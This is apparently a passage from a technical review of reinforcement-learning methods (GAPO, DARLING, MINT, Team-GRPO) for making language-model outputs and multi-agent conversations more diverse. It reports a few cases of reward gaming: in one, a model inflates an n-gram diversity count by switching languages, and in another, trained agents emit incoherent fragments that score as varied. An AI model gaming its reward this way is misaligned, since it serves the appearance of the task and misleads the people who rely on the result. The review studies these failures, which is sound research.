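Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, addressed models that give the same few answers when many are equally good. Their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), calculates rewards from a whole sampling group. The training task is to pick one item from a list of $L$ valid options. If $f$ is the share of valid responses in the sampling group that name the same item, then

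$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(f - \dfrac{1}{L}\right) & \text{if the item is on the list,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With four options and four samples, each response gets a reward of 0.5 if its item was picked three times and 1 if its item was picked once. The reward therefore pushes the model towards picking every item equally often.

The training also made answers more varied on questions without a list. When asked 500 times to name something such as a city or a celebrity, Qwen2.5-32B gave an average of 24 different answers before training and 147 afterwards. The average for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 29 to 112.

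On eight creative writing tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model's average embedding distance between responses rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Short poems, however, became more varied in wording but little more varied in content. A measure of their lexical diversity rose from 0.73 to 0.93, while their embedding distance rose only from 0.17 to 0.20.

Accuracy on standard tests stayed roughly the same, with small changes in both directions. On school mathematics, it fell from 83.5% to 77.2% when scored by exact matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% when scored by more flexible matching. The tests used about 200 questions each, so small changes mean little.

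GAPO's only quality check is whether an answer is on the list. This works for naming cities, where any valid answer will do. Anschel and colleagues acknowledge that the reward assumes equally valid answers. If the list contained the four clinic sites, GAPO would train the model to choose Harbour as often as Hilltop.

### DARLING: quality times semantic rarity

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) handles answers of unequal quality. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human labels to detect whether two responses mean the same thing. During the language model's training, it writes eight responses to each prompt, and the classifier groups those with the same meaning. Each response's reward is its reward-model score multiplied by its rarity, the share of the other responses that differ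 from it in meaning.

The table compares models trained on 10,000 prompts from real users. The length-corrected win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares answers. The number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench, a test of semantic variety.

| Model | Training | Win rate (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 |
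| Llama-3.1-8B | DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Quality only | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | DARLING | 80.4 | 4.26 |

Training on quality alone reduced diversity, sharply for the smaller model. DARLING mostly preserved the smaller model's original diversity and increased the larger model's. It also improved quality more than quality-only training did, perhaps because varied samples gave the algorithm more good answers to reinforce.

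Mathematics gives a more objective test, because a program can check the answers. DARLING raised the share of problems that a model solved on a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The share with at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger, as more varied attempts covered more of the possible solutions.

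Li and colleagues also tested other versions of the reward, including one that rescaled quality and diversity and added them instead of multiplying. With this version, the smaller model gave 5.23 distinct answers instead of 5.49 and had a win rate of 53.2% instead of 55.2%. The choice between adding and multiplying mattered much less than the nonsense example suggests, probably because a competent model seldom writes nonsense, so the algorithm rarely has any to reinforce.

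The choice of diversity measure mattered more. Replacing the classifier with a count of unique four-word sequences reduced the number of distinct answers to 3.59. In mathematics, the model learned to inflate that count by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its accuracy on a single attempt fell below that of a model trained only for quality.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) responds to this risk by using lexical and embedding-based measures only for evaluation. Its reward instead depends partly on how often a story's genre, style and tone recur within the sampling group. Rewording a story can't change its genre, but a model could still put the same plot into several genres.

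Albalak and colleagues question whether directly rewarding creative answers is the best approach, because training makes those answers more common. They trained a separate model to write a short hint for each prompt and kept the answering model frozen. With these hints, an average of 22.8 out of 64 responses per prompt were new, good and distinct from each other. They also trained two alternatives, DARLING and a method that multiplies quality by mean embedding distance, and neither averaged more than 16.4. The hint model's reward included novelty relative to a set of reference answers, and the alternatives' rewards did not, so part of its lead may come from the reward rather than the hints.

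GAPO and DARLING both increase diversity among responses sampled independently from one model, so any benefit for models that converse with each other has to be inferred. The inference is most plausible for opening messages, when copies of one model have similar prompts and haven't yet read each other's proposals. It is weaker for later messages, because a useful reply often has to build on an earlier one. Either reward, if applied to whole conversations, would favour differences between alternative conversations, even if all the agents within each conversation agreed.

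### MINT: changing moves between turns

Zhan and colleagues designed a reward for variety within a conversation. MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training) trains one supporter who replies to a person in distress. The classifier counts the moves in the new reply and in the supporter's previous one. After adding 0.1 to each count, a program converts the counts into shares $Q_t(k)$ and $P_{t-1}(k)$ for the ten moves. The novelty of the reply is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

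$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k) \log \frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)},$$

with a maximum of 5. Suppose the previous reply had one sentence of validation and one of advice. A new reply with the same two moves scores 0. Replacing the advice with a question scores 0.80, and asking two questions scores 1.97.

The best version of MINT rescales quality and novelty to the range from 0 to 1 within each sampling group and adds them. The quality score comes from a reward model trained on preferences between counselling replies. Because the reward is a sum, poor replies can still be rewarded for novelty. By the formula, a reply with no recognisable move would score 0.62 in the example above, so the quality term has to outweigh that score.

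The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. An LLM judge scored empathy from 1 to 5.

| Method | Empathy | Moves per reply | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Prompt that lists earlier moves | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.40 |
| Quality only | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Quality and token-level variety | 4.58 | 5.57 | 0.57 |
| Quality and novelty (best MINT) | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and breadth | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |
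| Quality, novelty and breadth | 4.08 | 7.73 | 0.72 |

A separate breadth term rewards using many moves in one reply. It made the supporter talk about itself much more. It also made the conversation more repetitive, because a reply with nearly nine of the ten moves leaves almost nothing new for the next turn. A diversity reward can therefore backfire if it measures variety within a message when the designer wants variety between messages.

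Stickiness is hard to compare across methods because longer lists of moves overlap more by chance. If each reply contained $m$ of the ten moves at random, stickiness would be about $m/10$. The quality-only model's stickiness of 0.67 almost exactly matches the level expected by chance with 6.58 moves. MINT's 0.42 is below the expected 0.47, which suggests that the 4-billion-parameter model learned to change its moves. The 1.7-billion-parameter model probably didn't, since its stickiness was 0.51 both before training and after MINT, about the level expected by chance.

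Zhan and colleagues state that MINT beat all the alternatives on both empathy and stickiness, but the prompt that lists earlier moves reached a stickiness of 0.40 with both model sizes. MINT's advantage is combining fairly low stickiness with high empathy scores. The empathy scores also call for some caution, because the judge gave the human supporters only 2.90. The supporters' replies averaged 21 words, compared with 170 for MINT.

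The study also tested replies to fixed conversations between people, so the model never had to deal with the effects of its own earlier messages. MINT is closer to training a conversing group than GAPO or DARLING because it compares successive turns, but it trains only one speaker.

### When different behaviour pays

These methods assume that diversity is worth having. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) examines when a team can get a higher reward if its members behave differently. In its model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer rule combines the scores into the team reward. The gain from diversity is the team's best reward when agents can divide their effort differently minus its best reward when they must all divide it the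 same way.

The table gives this gain for four agents and four tasks. Under the maximum rule, one agent's full effort is enough, while under the minimum rule, the lowest effort or the worst task determines the score.

| Inner rule | Outer rule | What the team needs | Best reward, identical agents | Best reward, different agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Minimum | One agent on every task | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
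| Maximum | Mean | As many tasks covered as possible | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mean | Mean | Effort on any task | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maximum | Maximum | One agent on any one task | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | Maximum | All agents on the same task | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top two rows, identical agents can earn a reward of at most 0.25, which they reach by spreading their effort evenly over the four tasks. Agents that behave differently can take one task each. More generally, Amir and colleagues prove that different behaviour brings no gain if the inner rule favours an even spread of effort among agents. If the rule favours concentrated effort and every task adds to the reward, different behaviour allows a higher reward unless the best identical plan puts everyone on a single task.

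Their experiments supported the theory. In a simple game with four agents and four tasks, agents trained by reinforcement learning reached the predicted gains. In a simulation where agents had to move to several goals, diversity helped only under the rules in the top two rows. These agents were not language models. The theory also compares the best possible behaviours, which training may not find.

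The gain in the fourth row is zero because the model has no uncertainty, so every agent can work on a task that earns a reward. A group looking for one best idea is still a standard case for diversity, because in practice the agents don't know which idea will work. If each idea has a 20% chance of success, three agents with the same idea succeed 20% of the time, while at least one of three independent ideas succeeds 49% of the time ($1 - 0.8^3$). The group benefits only if it can recognise the successful idea, which a majority vote among three different proposals would not do.

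Some tasks require all agents to make the same choice. If three agents write parts of one program, they all have to use the same date format. If each picks one of two formats at random, all three match only a quarter of the time, and a bonus for different choices would make the program worse.

A hidden profile combines both kinds of task. The clinic agents need to report different facts, as in the first row of the table, and then vote for the same site. Copies of one policy can report different facts because their prompts contain different private facts. Amir and colleagues similarly found that agents with shared parameters can behave differently once they observe enough about each other. But a diversity bonus on the whole conversation would also reward the agents for disagreeing in the final vote. Limiting the bonus to the messages before the vote would avoid this, although none of GAPO,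 DARLING and MINT tests such a limit.

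## How the training algorithm can cancel a diversity reward

A well-designed diversity bonus can still have no effect on training. GRPO subtracts the sampling group's average reward from each sample's reward, so if the bonus also raises that average, part of the bonus is lost. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO keeps less than half of a typical bonus for differing from the other samples, and none of it with two samples per prompt.

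### When subtracting the average is harmless

An algorithm can subtract any amount from a response's reward without changing the average update, as long as the amount doesn't depend on that response. The same is true of the baselines that Ben-Gal and Tong analyse for agents. The subtraction pushes all responses equally, and because probabilities must add up to 1, its effect cancels out over many groups.

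With ordinary rewards, the other responses' scores meet this condition. For example, whether one answer to a mathematics problem is right doesn't affect whether the others are. GRPO's average also includes the response's own reward, but *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that this only multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of responses in the sampling group, and doesn't change its direction.

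Rewards for rarity or distance violate the condition. Changing one response changes its distance to the others, which changes their rewards and the average. Anschel and colleagues argued that GAPO's reward for rare answers leaves the update unbiased because the model's parameters don't appear in the reward. As Gao and colleagues point out, the problem is that the average depends on the response it is used to evaluate.

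### Own value and externality

Gao and colleagues describe each possible response $y$ with two numbers. Its *own value* is the reward it can expect for itself. Its *externality* is the total reward that the other $K-1$ samples can expect when $y$ is in their group:

$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{K} \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y_1 = y] .$$

They prove that, apart from step size, the expected update always favours responses with a high value of

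$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y),$$

and that only the weight $\alpha$ depends on the training rule.

| Training rule | Weight $\alpha$ on the externality |
|---|---|
| True gradient of the group's average reward | $+1$ |
| Rewards with no group average subtracted | $0$ |
| GRPO | $-1/(K-1)$ |

Apart from the rescaling, GRPO credits a response with its own reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. Averaged over all the groups that contain $y$, its own reward is $\text{own}(y)$ and the other rewards add up to $\text{ext}(y)$, so subtracting their mean contributes $-\text{ext}(y)/(K-1)$. With an ordinary reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every response and drops out. In the true gradient, $\text{ext}(y)$ has a weight of $+1$ because making $y$ more likely changes the whole group's reward, including the rewards of the other samples.

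The two proposals for reducing missed appointments, a text reminder and a free taxi, both have quality 0.8. The reward is $Q \times (1 + 2D)$, where $D$ is 1 if the other sample contains a different idea and 0 if it contains the same one. With two samples per prompt, different proposals get a reward of 2.4 each and identical ones get 0.8 each. In both cases the two rewards are equal, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero, whether the pair contains two good ideas or repeats one.

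The table shows the expected values if the model suggests the reminder 90% of the time.

| Response | Own value | Externality | True gradient | No average subtracted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free taxi | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.48 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Text reminder | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0 |

The true gradient favours the rarer idea by 2.56 and a rule with no average favours it by 1.28, but GRPO gives it no advantage.

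If the qualities differ, the bonus can do harm. Suppose the taxi has a quality of only 0.6. Without a bonus, GRPO gives the reminder an advantage of +0.1 and the taxi −0.1. With the bonus, the rewards are 2.4 and 1.8, and the advantages grow to +0.3 and −0.3, which triples the pressure to drop the taxi.

### A zero-sum tournament

A response's reward minus the average reward of the others measures how far it is ahead of them, and these margins always add up to zero across the group. This is why Gao and colleagues call GRPO a tournament. A response can improve its position by earning more or by making the others earn less. Gao and colleagues compare this to natural selection in a small population, where harming a rival can be an advantage. In a group of two, an unusual answer raises both responses' diversity bonuses by the same amount, so neither gets ahead.

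With more samples, an unusual answer does get ahead, because it differs from every other sample while each of the others differs mainly from it. How much of the bonus survives is easy to calculate when the bonus is *symmetric*, meaning that both members of a pair earn the same amount for their difference. The effect on a response's own value then equals its effect on the externality. The true gradient gives the bonus a weight of $1 + 1 = 2$, and GRPO gives it $1 - 1/(K-1)$. The surviving share is

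$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)} .$$

| Samples per prompt | Share of the bonus that survives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 3/7 |
| 32 | 15/31 |

In the first taxi example, where both ideas have quality 0.8, GRPO with four samples favours the taxi by 0.85 instead of 2.56. GAPO used 32 samples, so it retained nearly half of its reward for rare answers. This helps explain why its models still became more varied.

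The share never reaches one half, because as the number of samples grows, GRPO approaches the rule that subtracts no average, which ignores externalities. A designer might reasonably want that rule, since it credits each response only for its own reward. But GRPO's weight on the externality is negative at every group size, so it rewards a response for lowering the others' scores, which no designer would want.

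Larger groups don't always bring GRPO closer to the best result. Gao and colleagues calculated where training would settle for a reward that multiplies correctness by the number of strategies in the group. With two samples per group, GRPO reached 67% of the score that the true gradient would reach. With eight, it reached 44%, because it settled on a single correct strategy.

The training algorithm cancels a diversity reward completely when every sample receives a single score given to the whole group, because all the advantages are then zero. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had this problem when they trained a model to produce answers in stated proportions, such as a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, because only a set of answers can match a proportion. Dividing 256 answers into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores didn't reduce the error. They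 then credited each answer with the difference between its target probability and its frequency among the *other* answers, which lowered the probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041.

### When a larger coefficient repairs the loss

The designer can compensate by raising the weight on diversity until the surviving part is large enough. For a symmetric bonus added to quality, the required multiplier is $2(K-1)/(K-2)$, which is 3 for four samples and 7/3 for eight. With two samples, no multiplier works because the surviving part is zero.

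The remedy is less reliable when the reward multiplies quality by diversity. The better response in a pair earns a larger bonus, even though the two differ equally from each other. This gap only moves reward from one response to the other, so it does not affect the true gradient. GRPO amplifies the gap, however, and raising the weight amplifies it further. Gao and colleagues prove that, in general, no weight makes GRPO's update match the true gradient for such rewards.

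The mismatch can still be small. The table gives the group's reward after training with GRPO, as a percentage of the reward that training with the true gradient would achieve. The figures were calculated exactly, on small sets of answers.

| Samples | Same-or-different test, usual weight | Same-or-different test, best weight | Embedding distance, usual weight | Embedding distance, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
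| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 11 |
| 4 | 88 | 100 | 61 | 89 |
| 8 | 93 | 99.8 | 70 | 96 |

DARLING, Li and colleagues' method that multiplies quality by rarity, uses eight samples and a same-or-different classifier. This setup is one of the milder cases, so the tournament doesn't contradict DARLING's good results.

Other common parts of GRPO don't restore the bonus. With two samples, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which reward was higher, and a symmetric bonus can't change that. Many implementations also use *clipping*, which limits how far one batch can change a response's probability. Clipping affects the path of training, but Gao and colleagues prove that it doesn't change which policies training can settle on.

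### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group. If $\bar r(\mathcal{G})$ is the average reward of the sampling group $\mathcal{G}$, the advantage of response $k$ is

$$A_k = K\big[\bar r(\mathcal{G}) - \bar r(\mathcal{G} \setminus \{y_k\})\big],$$

where the second average comes from recalculating all the rewards as if response $k$ had never existed. This is a difference reward applied to samples instead of agents. The recalculated average doesn't depend on response $k$, so subtracting it is harmless, and the expected update is the true gradient.

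Suppose the model proposes the reminder twice, with quality 0.8, and the taxi once, now with quality 0.5. Under $Q \times (1 + 2D)$, where $D$ is the average distance to the other two samples, the rewards are 1.6, 1.6 and 1.5.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Group average without it | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1.6 | +0.03 | 1.95 | −1.15 |
| Reminder | 1.6 | +0.03 | 1.95 | −1.15 |
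| Taxi | 1.5 | −0.07 | 0.80 | +2.30 |

GRPO discourages the taxi because it scores slightly below the others. But without the taxi, the reminders would score lower, and the group's average would fall from 1.57 to 0.80. Team-GRPO rewards the taxi for that difference.

With two samples, removing one leaves a single response with nothing to compare it to. Team-GRPO then credits each response with the pair's combined reward minus the usual total, which it estimates from the other response and the rest of the batch. In the original taxi example, the total is 4.8 for different ideas and 1.6 for identical ones, so any estimate between those values encourages pairs with different ideas and discourages pairs with identical ones.

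The correction takes almost no extra computation when the reward depends on distances between pairs, because the program already has a table of them and can delete one row and one column at a time. If a judge has to score the whole set, Team-GRPO needs $K$ extra judgments per group.

It does make the updates noisier. In an exact calculation for one reward and one randomly chosen policy, the variance with 4, 8 and 16 samples was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of a GRPO variant that leaves a response's own reward out of the average. With three samples, the ratio was 5.3, because the reduced group has only two members. Using more prompts per batch reduces this noise but not GRPO's error, which was 39% to 86% of the true gradient in the same calculation.

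Other methods reach the same gradient for particular rewards. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds each response's contribution to the group's diversity after GRPO has subtracted the average, so the subtraction can't cancel it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.8% accuracy on six mathematics tests when trained with SetPO, compared with 47.2% when trained with GRPO without any diversity term. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a diversity bonus and how much came from crediting it correctly.

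*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) samples more responses than one set needs, scores many overlapping subsets of them, and credits each response with the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. This works with any way of scoring a set, but it requires more samples than the set size, so it cannot train on pairs with only two samples.

### Four options with known qualities

To check the theory on a real language model, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response earned a bonus equal to the share of other samples that chose a different option. The table shows how often the trained models chose each option.

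| Training rule | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 samples | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, 4 samples | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| No average subtracted, 8 samples | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 samples | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

In all 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the shares differed from the predictions by a total of at most 0.018 over the four options. Tripling the bonus for GRPO with four samples produced almost the same result as Team-GRPO, as the formula for the coefficient predicts. With Team-GRPO, 4% of answers go to a worthless option. Team-GRPO maximizes the reward as written, so a poorly chosen diversity weight does more damage when the algorithm no longer cancels the diversity reward.

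### Matching the spread of public opinion

GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the answers people gave in many countries. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Over many samples, the model should give each answer as often as people in that country do. The reward for a response with answer $y$ is $2t(y)$ minus the fraction of the other samples with the same answer, where $t(y)$ is the share of people in that country who chose $y$.

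With two samples, matching responses receive the same penalty, so the penalty cancels. The remaining term, $2t(y)$, is highest for the most common answer. If people in a country split 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% across four answers, the theory predicts that a model trained using GRPO with two samples will always give the most common one. With eight samples, the model should give that answer 67.5% of the time, the next most common 32.5% of the time and the other two never.

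The researchers trained for 200 steps of 256 responses each and tested the models on 510 unseen questions. The error in the table is the sum of squared differences between the model's answer shares and the survey's. The error was 0.197 before training.

| Training rule | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| No average subtracted | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
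| Arabi and colleagues' credit, average subtracted | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Poly-EPO, scored on pairs | cannot run | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

GRPO with two samples made the model much worse than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of its answers were the same. Dividing by the standard deviation didn't help, with errors of 0.508 for two samples and 0.207 for four. Smaller changes to the model also don't explain Team-GRPO's lower error. When Gao and colleagues compared checkpoints that had moved equally far from the original model, Team-GRPO's error with two samples was still about 0.21 lower than GRPO's.

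Poly-EPO does about as well as Team-GRPO wherever it can run, so the accuracy comes from following the true gradient, which several methods can do. Arabi and colleagues had already proved that subtracting the average from their credit pushes the model towards fewer answers, with a strength inversely proportional to the group size. The results are consistent with this, since their method trails with four samples and catches up with eight.

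### Open-ended answers

Survey answers are single letters, but Gao and colleagues also trained the same model on longer text, using 4,000 prompts from real users and the reward $Q \times (1 + 2D)$, where $Q$ is the quality score from a reward model and $D$ is the average embedding distance to the other samples. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the models on 400 prompts from NoveltyBench, with ten samples per prompt. *Utility* adds up the quality of the new ideas among the ten samples, with less weight on later ones.

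| Training rule | Utility | Distinct answers | Quality of first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 samples | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 samples | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 samples | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime below 50, the model trained by GRPO with two samples answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Team-GRPO mostly preserved the diversity the model already had. Its first sample was somewhat worse, so a user who reads only one answer would do slightly better with the GRPO model.

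Increasing the diversity weight from 1 to 2 reduced GRPO's distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65, consistent with the two-sample formula. With Team-GRPO, the same change raised them from 4.01 to 4.56. Team-GRPO's advantage also held when the models had moved equally far from the original, and when Claude Sonnet 5.5 grouped and scored the answers to 100 of the prompts. The second judge was a useful check because the training reward and the benchmark's scorer belong to the same family of reward models.

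GRPO with eight samples lost diversity here, whereas DARLING's models kept or gained it with the same number, plausibly because the rewards differ in form. DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, so a fully repeated answer gets a reward of zero. Under $Q \times (1 + 2D)$, the same answer keeps its quality score, and the bonus for sensible answers is often small because the embedding distances between them tend to be small. A bonus this weak may stop working when it is cut by more than half, even though a stronger one can still work.

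The paper is a recent preprint, and all its training experiments use one model. The identity follows from a few lines of algebra, so it needs less outside confirmation. How much diversity GRPO loses with other models and rewards is much less certain.

### When the samples are whole conversations

The theorem assumes that the samples are independent answers to one prompt and that the reward treats the other samples alike. Neither condition holds for members of a conversing group, since they read each other's messages and often have different roles. The theorem can still apply when each sample is a complete conversation, as when GRPO compares separate runs of the clinic task. *DecArena* (2026) trains groups of agents this way, with eight runs of each task.

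A diversity bonus *within* a conversation is then not cancelled. Suppose the clinic manager's question produces two conversations. The agents propose different ideas in the first, which earns 2.4, and repeat one idea in the second, which earns 0.8. Neither score depends on the other conversation, so GRPO gives the varied one +0.8 and the repetitive one −0.8, even with only two samples. MASCOT's indicator for distinct speakers is safe for the same reason, and Gao and colleagues list MAGRPO as unaffected.

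The tournament arises again if the reward compares conversations with each other, for instance by adding a bonus when a group's final plan differs from the plans in other runs. The theorem then applies to conversations instead of responses, and with two runs a symmetric bonus cancels out. Team-GRPO could correct this by recalculating the scores with one conversation left out, but Gao and colleagues did not test it on conversations.

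An algorithm could also make the agents compete by subtracting the average reward within their conversation from each agent's reward. With a team reward, every advantage would be zero. With individual rewards, helping another agent would lower an agent's own advantage. If all three clinic agents vote for Hilltop and earn 1 each, their advantages are zero. If only Agent A votes for Hilltop, A gets +0.67. Agent A would then do best by learning the others' facts and withholding its own. The exact weight of $-1/(K-1)$ wouldn't apply here, because one agent's message affects what the others write next, but each agent would still have an incentive to lower the others' rewards.

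Averaging over runs avoids this problem, even when the average is specific to one agent. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's reward with the average over the steps in which that agent was active, across all runs of a task. It uses separate averages because agents that act at different times can have very different average rewards, and a single average for all agents made training unstable. The paper reports gains over plain GRPO of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search.

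*Stronger-MAS* raises the separate problem that agents' histories differ, so they answer different prompts from the second turn on. If the runs are independent, the reward of one run still doesn't depend on a message in another. *Dr. Kernel* derives its result for multi-turn runs with different histories, and there too subtracting the average only rescales the expected update. Comparing unlike prompts therefore adds noise that more runs can average out, whereas more runs of the same size don't restore a diversity bonus that the subtraction has cancelled.

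## High diversity scores without diverse ideas

Team-GRPO and similar corrections make a model follow its diversity reward more closely, which helps only if a high reward means diverse ideas. Most diversity rewards compare text embeddings. Two embeddings can be far apart because the texts contain different ideas or because they contain different kinds of nonsense, as happened in an experiment on long conversations.

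### A thousand rounds without a topic

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a language model talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a task. The prompt gave each agent a name and told it to do whatever it wanted, alone or with the others. Agents could see recent messages and search a memory of older ones. In the main test, five models were run three times each. The whole study covers ten models and 73 conditions, most lasting 200 rounds.

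The researchers divided each run into blocks of ten rounds and tracked several measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Result over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Number of different words used so far | Still growing at the end |
| Within-run diversity | Embedding distance between the current block and the first block | Rose early, then levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds |
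| Cross-run diversity | Average distance between separate runs at the same point | Stayed low |
| Vendi Score divided by the number of texts | Variety among short passages from one part of the run | Fell from 0.716 in the first third to 0.696 in the last |

In the last 200 rounds, the agents still introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice the rate expected from drawing words at random with the same overall frequencies. But the conversation's meaning stayed close to where it started.

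Kong and colleagues call this *semantic collapse*. The term is rather strong for these figures, since the distance from the start levels off instead of shrinking and the Vendi Score falls by only 0.02. The narrowing is clearer in a separate analysis that sorts words into topics without using embeddings. The effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

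### The comparison with Reddit

Judging whether 0.19 is a small distance requires a comparison with human discussions. Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and gave each one to three-agent groups from four model families. They cut the Reddit threads and model conversations to 20,000 tokens and compared each 200-token window with the first. The average distance was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for the models. The gap was wider for variety within each part of the discussion, where about 11 of every 20 short passages were effectively distinct in the human threads and about five in the model conversations.

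A Reddit thread sets a high standard for diversity, because it has many contributors and they often answer the original question without replying to each other. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap in distance only from 0.140 to 0.126, and the gap in the normalized Vendi Score from 0.313 to 0.225. This adjustment is an extrapolation, since the model groups always had three members and the human threads had more. Conversations among three people would be a fairer comparison.

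### Attempts to widen the conversation

The study tested 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, mixed groups of models and more agents. Only reinforcement learning produced a statistically significant increase in either kind of semantic diversity. However, most conditions had only three runs per model, so the tests could easily miss a moderate effect. For example, a prompt that told agents to avoid earlier topics raised average within-run diversity by 0.02 to 0.09 in all four models tested, but none of the increases was significant. The same prompt lowered cross-run diversity in three of the models.

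Raising the *temperature*, which makes the choice of each token more random, produced the largest gap between variety in wording and variety in meaning. Going from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, but its diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 within runs and from 0.45 to 0.02 across runs. Many of the messages at temperature 2 were strings of unrelated words and code fragments.

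### A reward for moving away from earlier messages

Kong and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its meaning moving. Training took place during the conversation. At each step, the current model wrote six candidate messages from the same point in the dialogue, and candidate $j$ received the reward

$$r_j = 0.7 \log(1 - s_{\text{recent},j} + \varepsilon) + 0.3 \log(1 - s_{\text{early},j} + \varepsilon).$$

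The first term penalizes similarity to the previous two rounds and to what the other agents wrote in the current round. The second penalizes similarity to the first three rounds. The small constant $\varepsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The update also included a penalty, with weight 0.1, for moving away from the original model's probabilities.

The researchers repeated this in three independent runs of 200 rounds. The table shows how the runs differed from those of the untrained model.

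| Measure | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-run diversity | +0.259 | 0.0003 |
| Within-run diversity, measured from rounds 1–10 | +0.403 | 0.00004 |
| Within-run diversity, measured from rounds 11–20 | +0.094 | 0.34 |

The third row shows that most of the movement within a run was a jump near the beginning, with no clear evidence of further exploration, even though the first two rows look like a success. Vocabulary also stopped growing early, unlike in the untrained runs.

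The reason for this pattern is visible in the transcripts. The agents had stopped writing coherent language and were repeating a small set of words, symbols and code fragments. One run kept repeating "next step" in English and Chinese, and another repeated fragments containing "mathematical" and "ways".

### Why the score rose

The reward contains no term for quality. Suppose a sensible reply has a similarity of 0.6 to recent messages and 0.5 to the early ones. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, its reward is −0.85. A string of nonsense with a similarity of 0.1 to both gets −0.11, so the update favours the nonsense. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model counteracts this, and it was too weak to keep the text coherent.

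Repetition should have lowered the reward, since the first term compares each message with recent rounds. One likely reason it persisted is that GRPO only compares the six candidates with each other. Once all six repeat similar fragments, they get the same penalty, and subtracting the average removes it. A message in round 50 can also copy round 20 without any penalty, because the reward compares it only with rounds 1–3, 48, 49 and the current round.

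Each candidate's reward depends on earlier messages and other agents, not on the other five candidates, so the tournament effect from the previous section is not the cause.

The reward had no term for differences between the three runs. Cross-run diversity rose because each run converged on different fragments, and an embedding model places "next step" far from "mathematical" whether or not the surrounding text makes sense. Training also changed the model separately in each run, so the trained score compares conversations from three different models, while the baseline compares three conversations from the same model. That difference alone could increase the distance.

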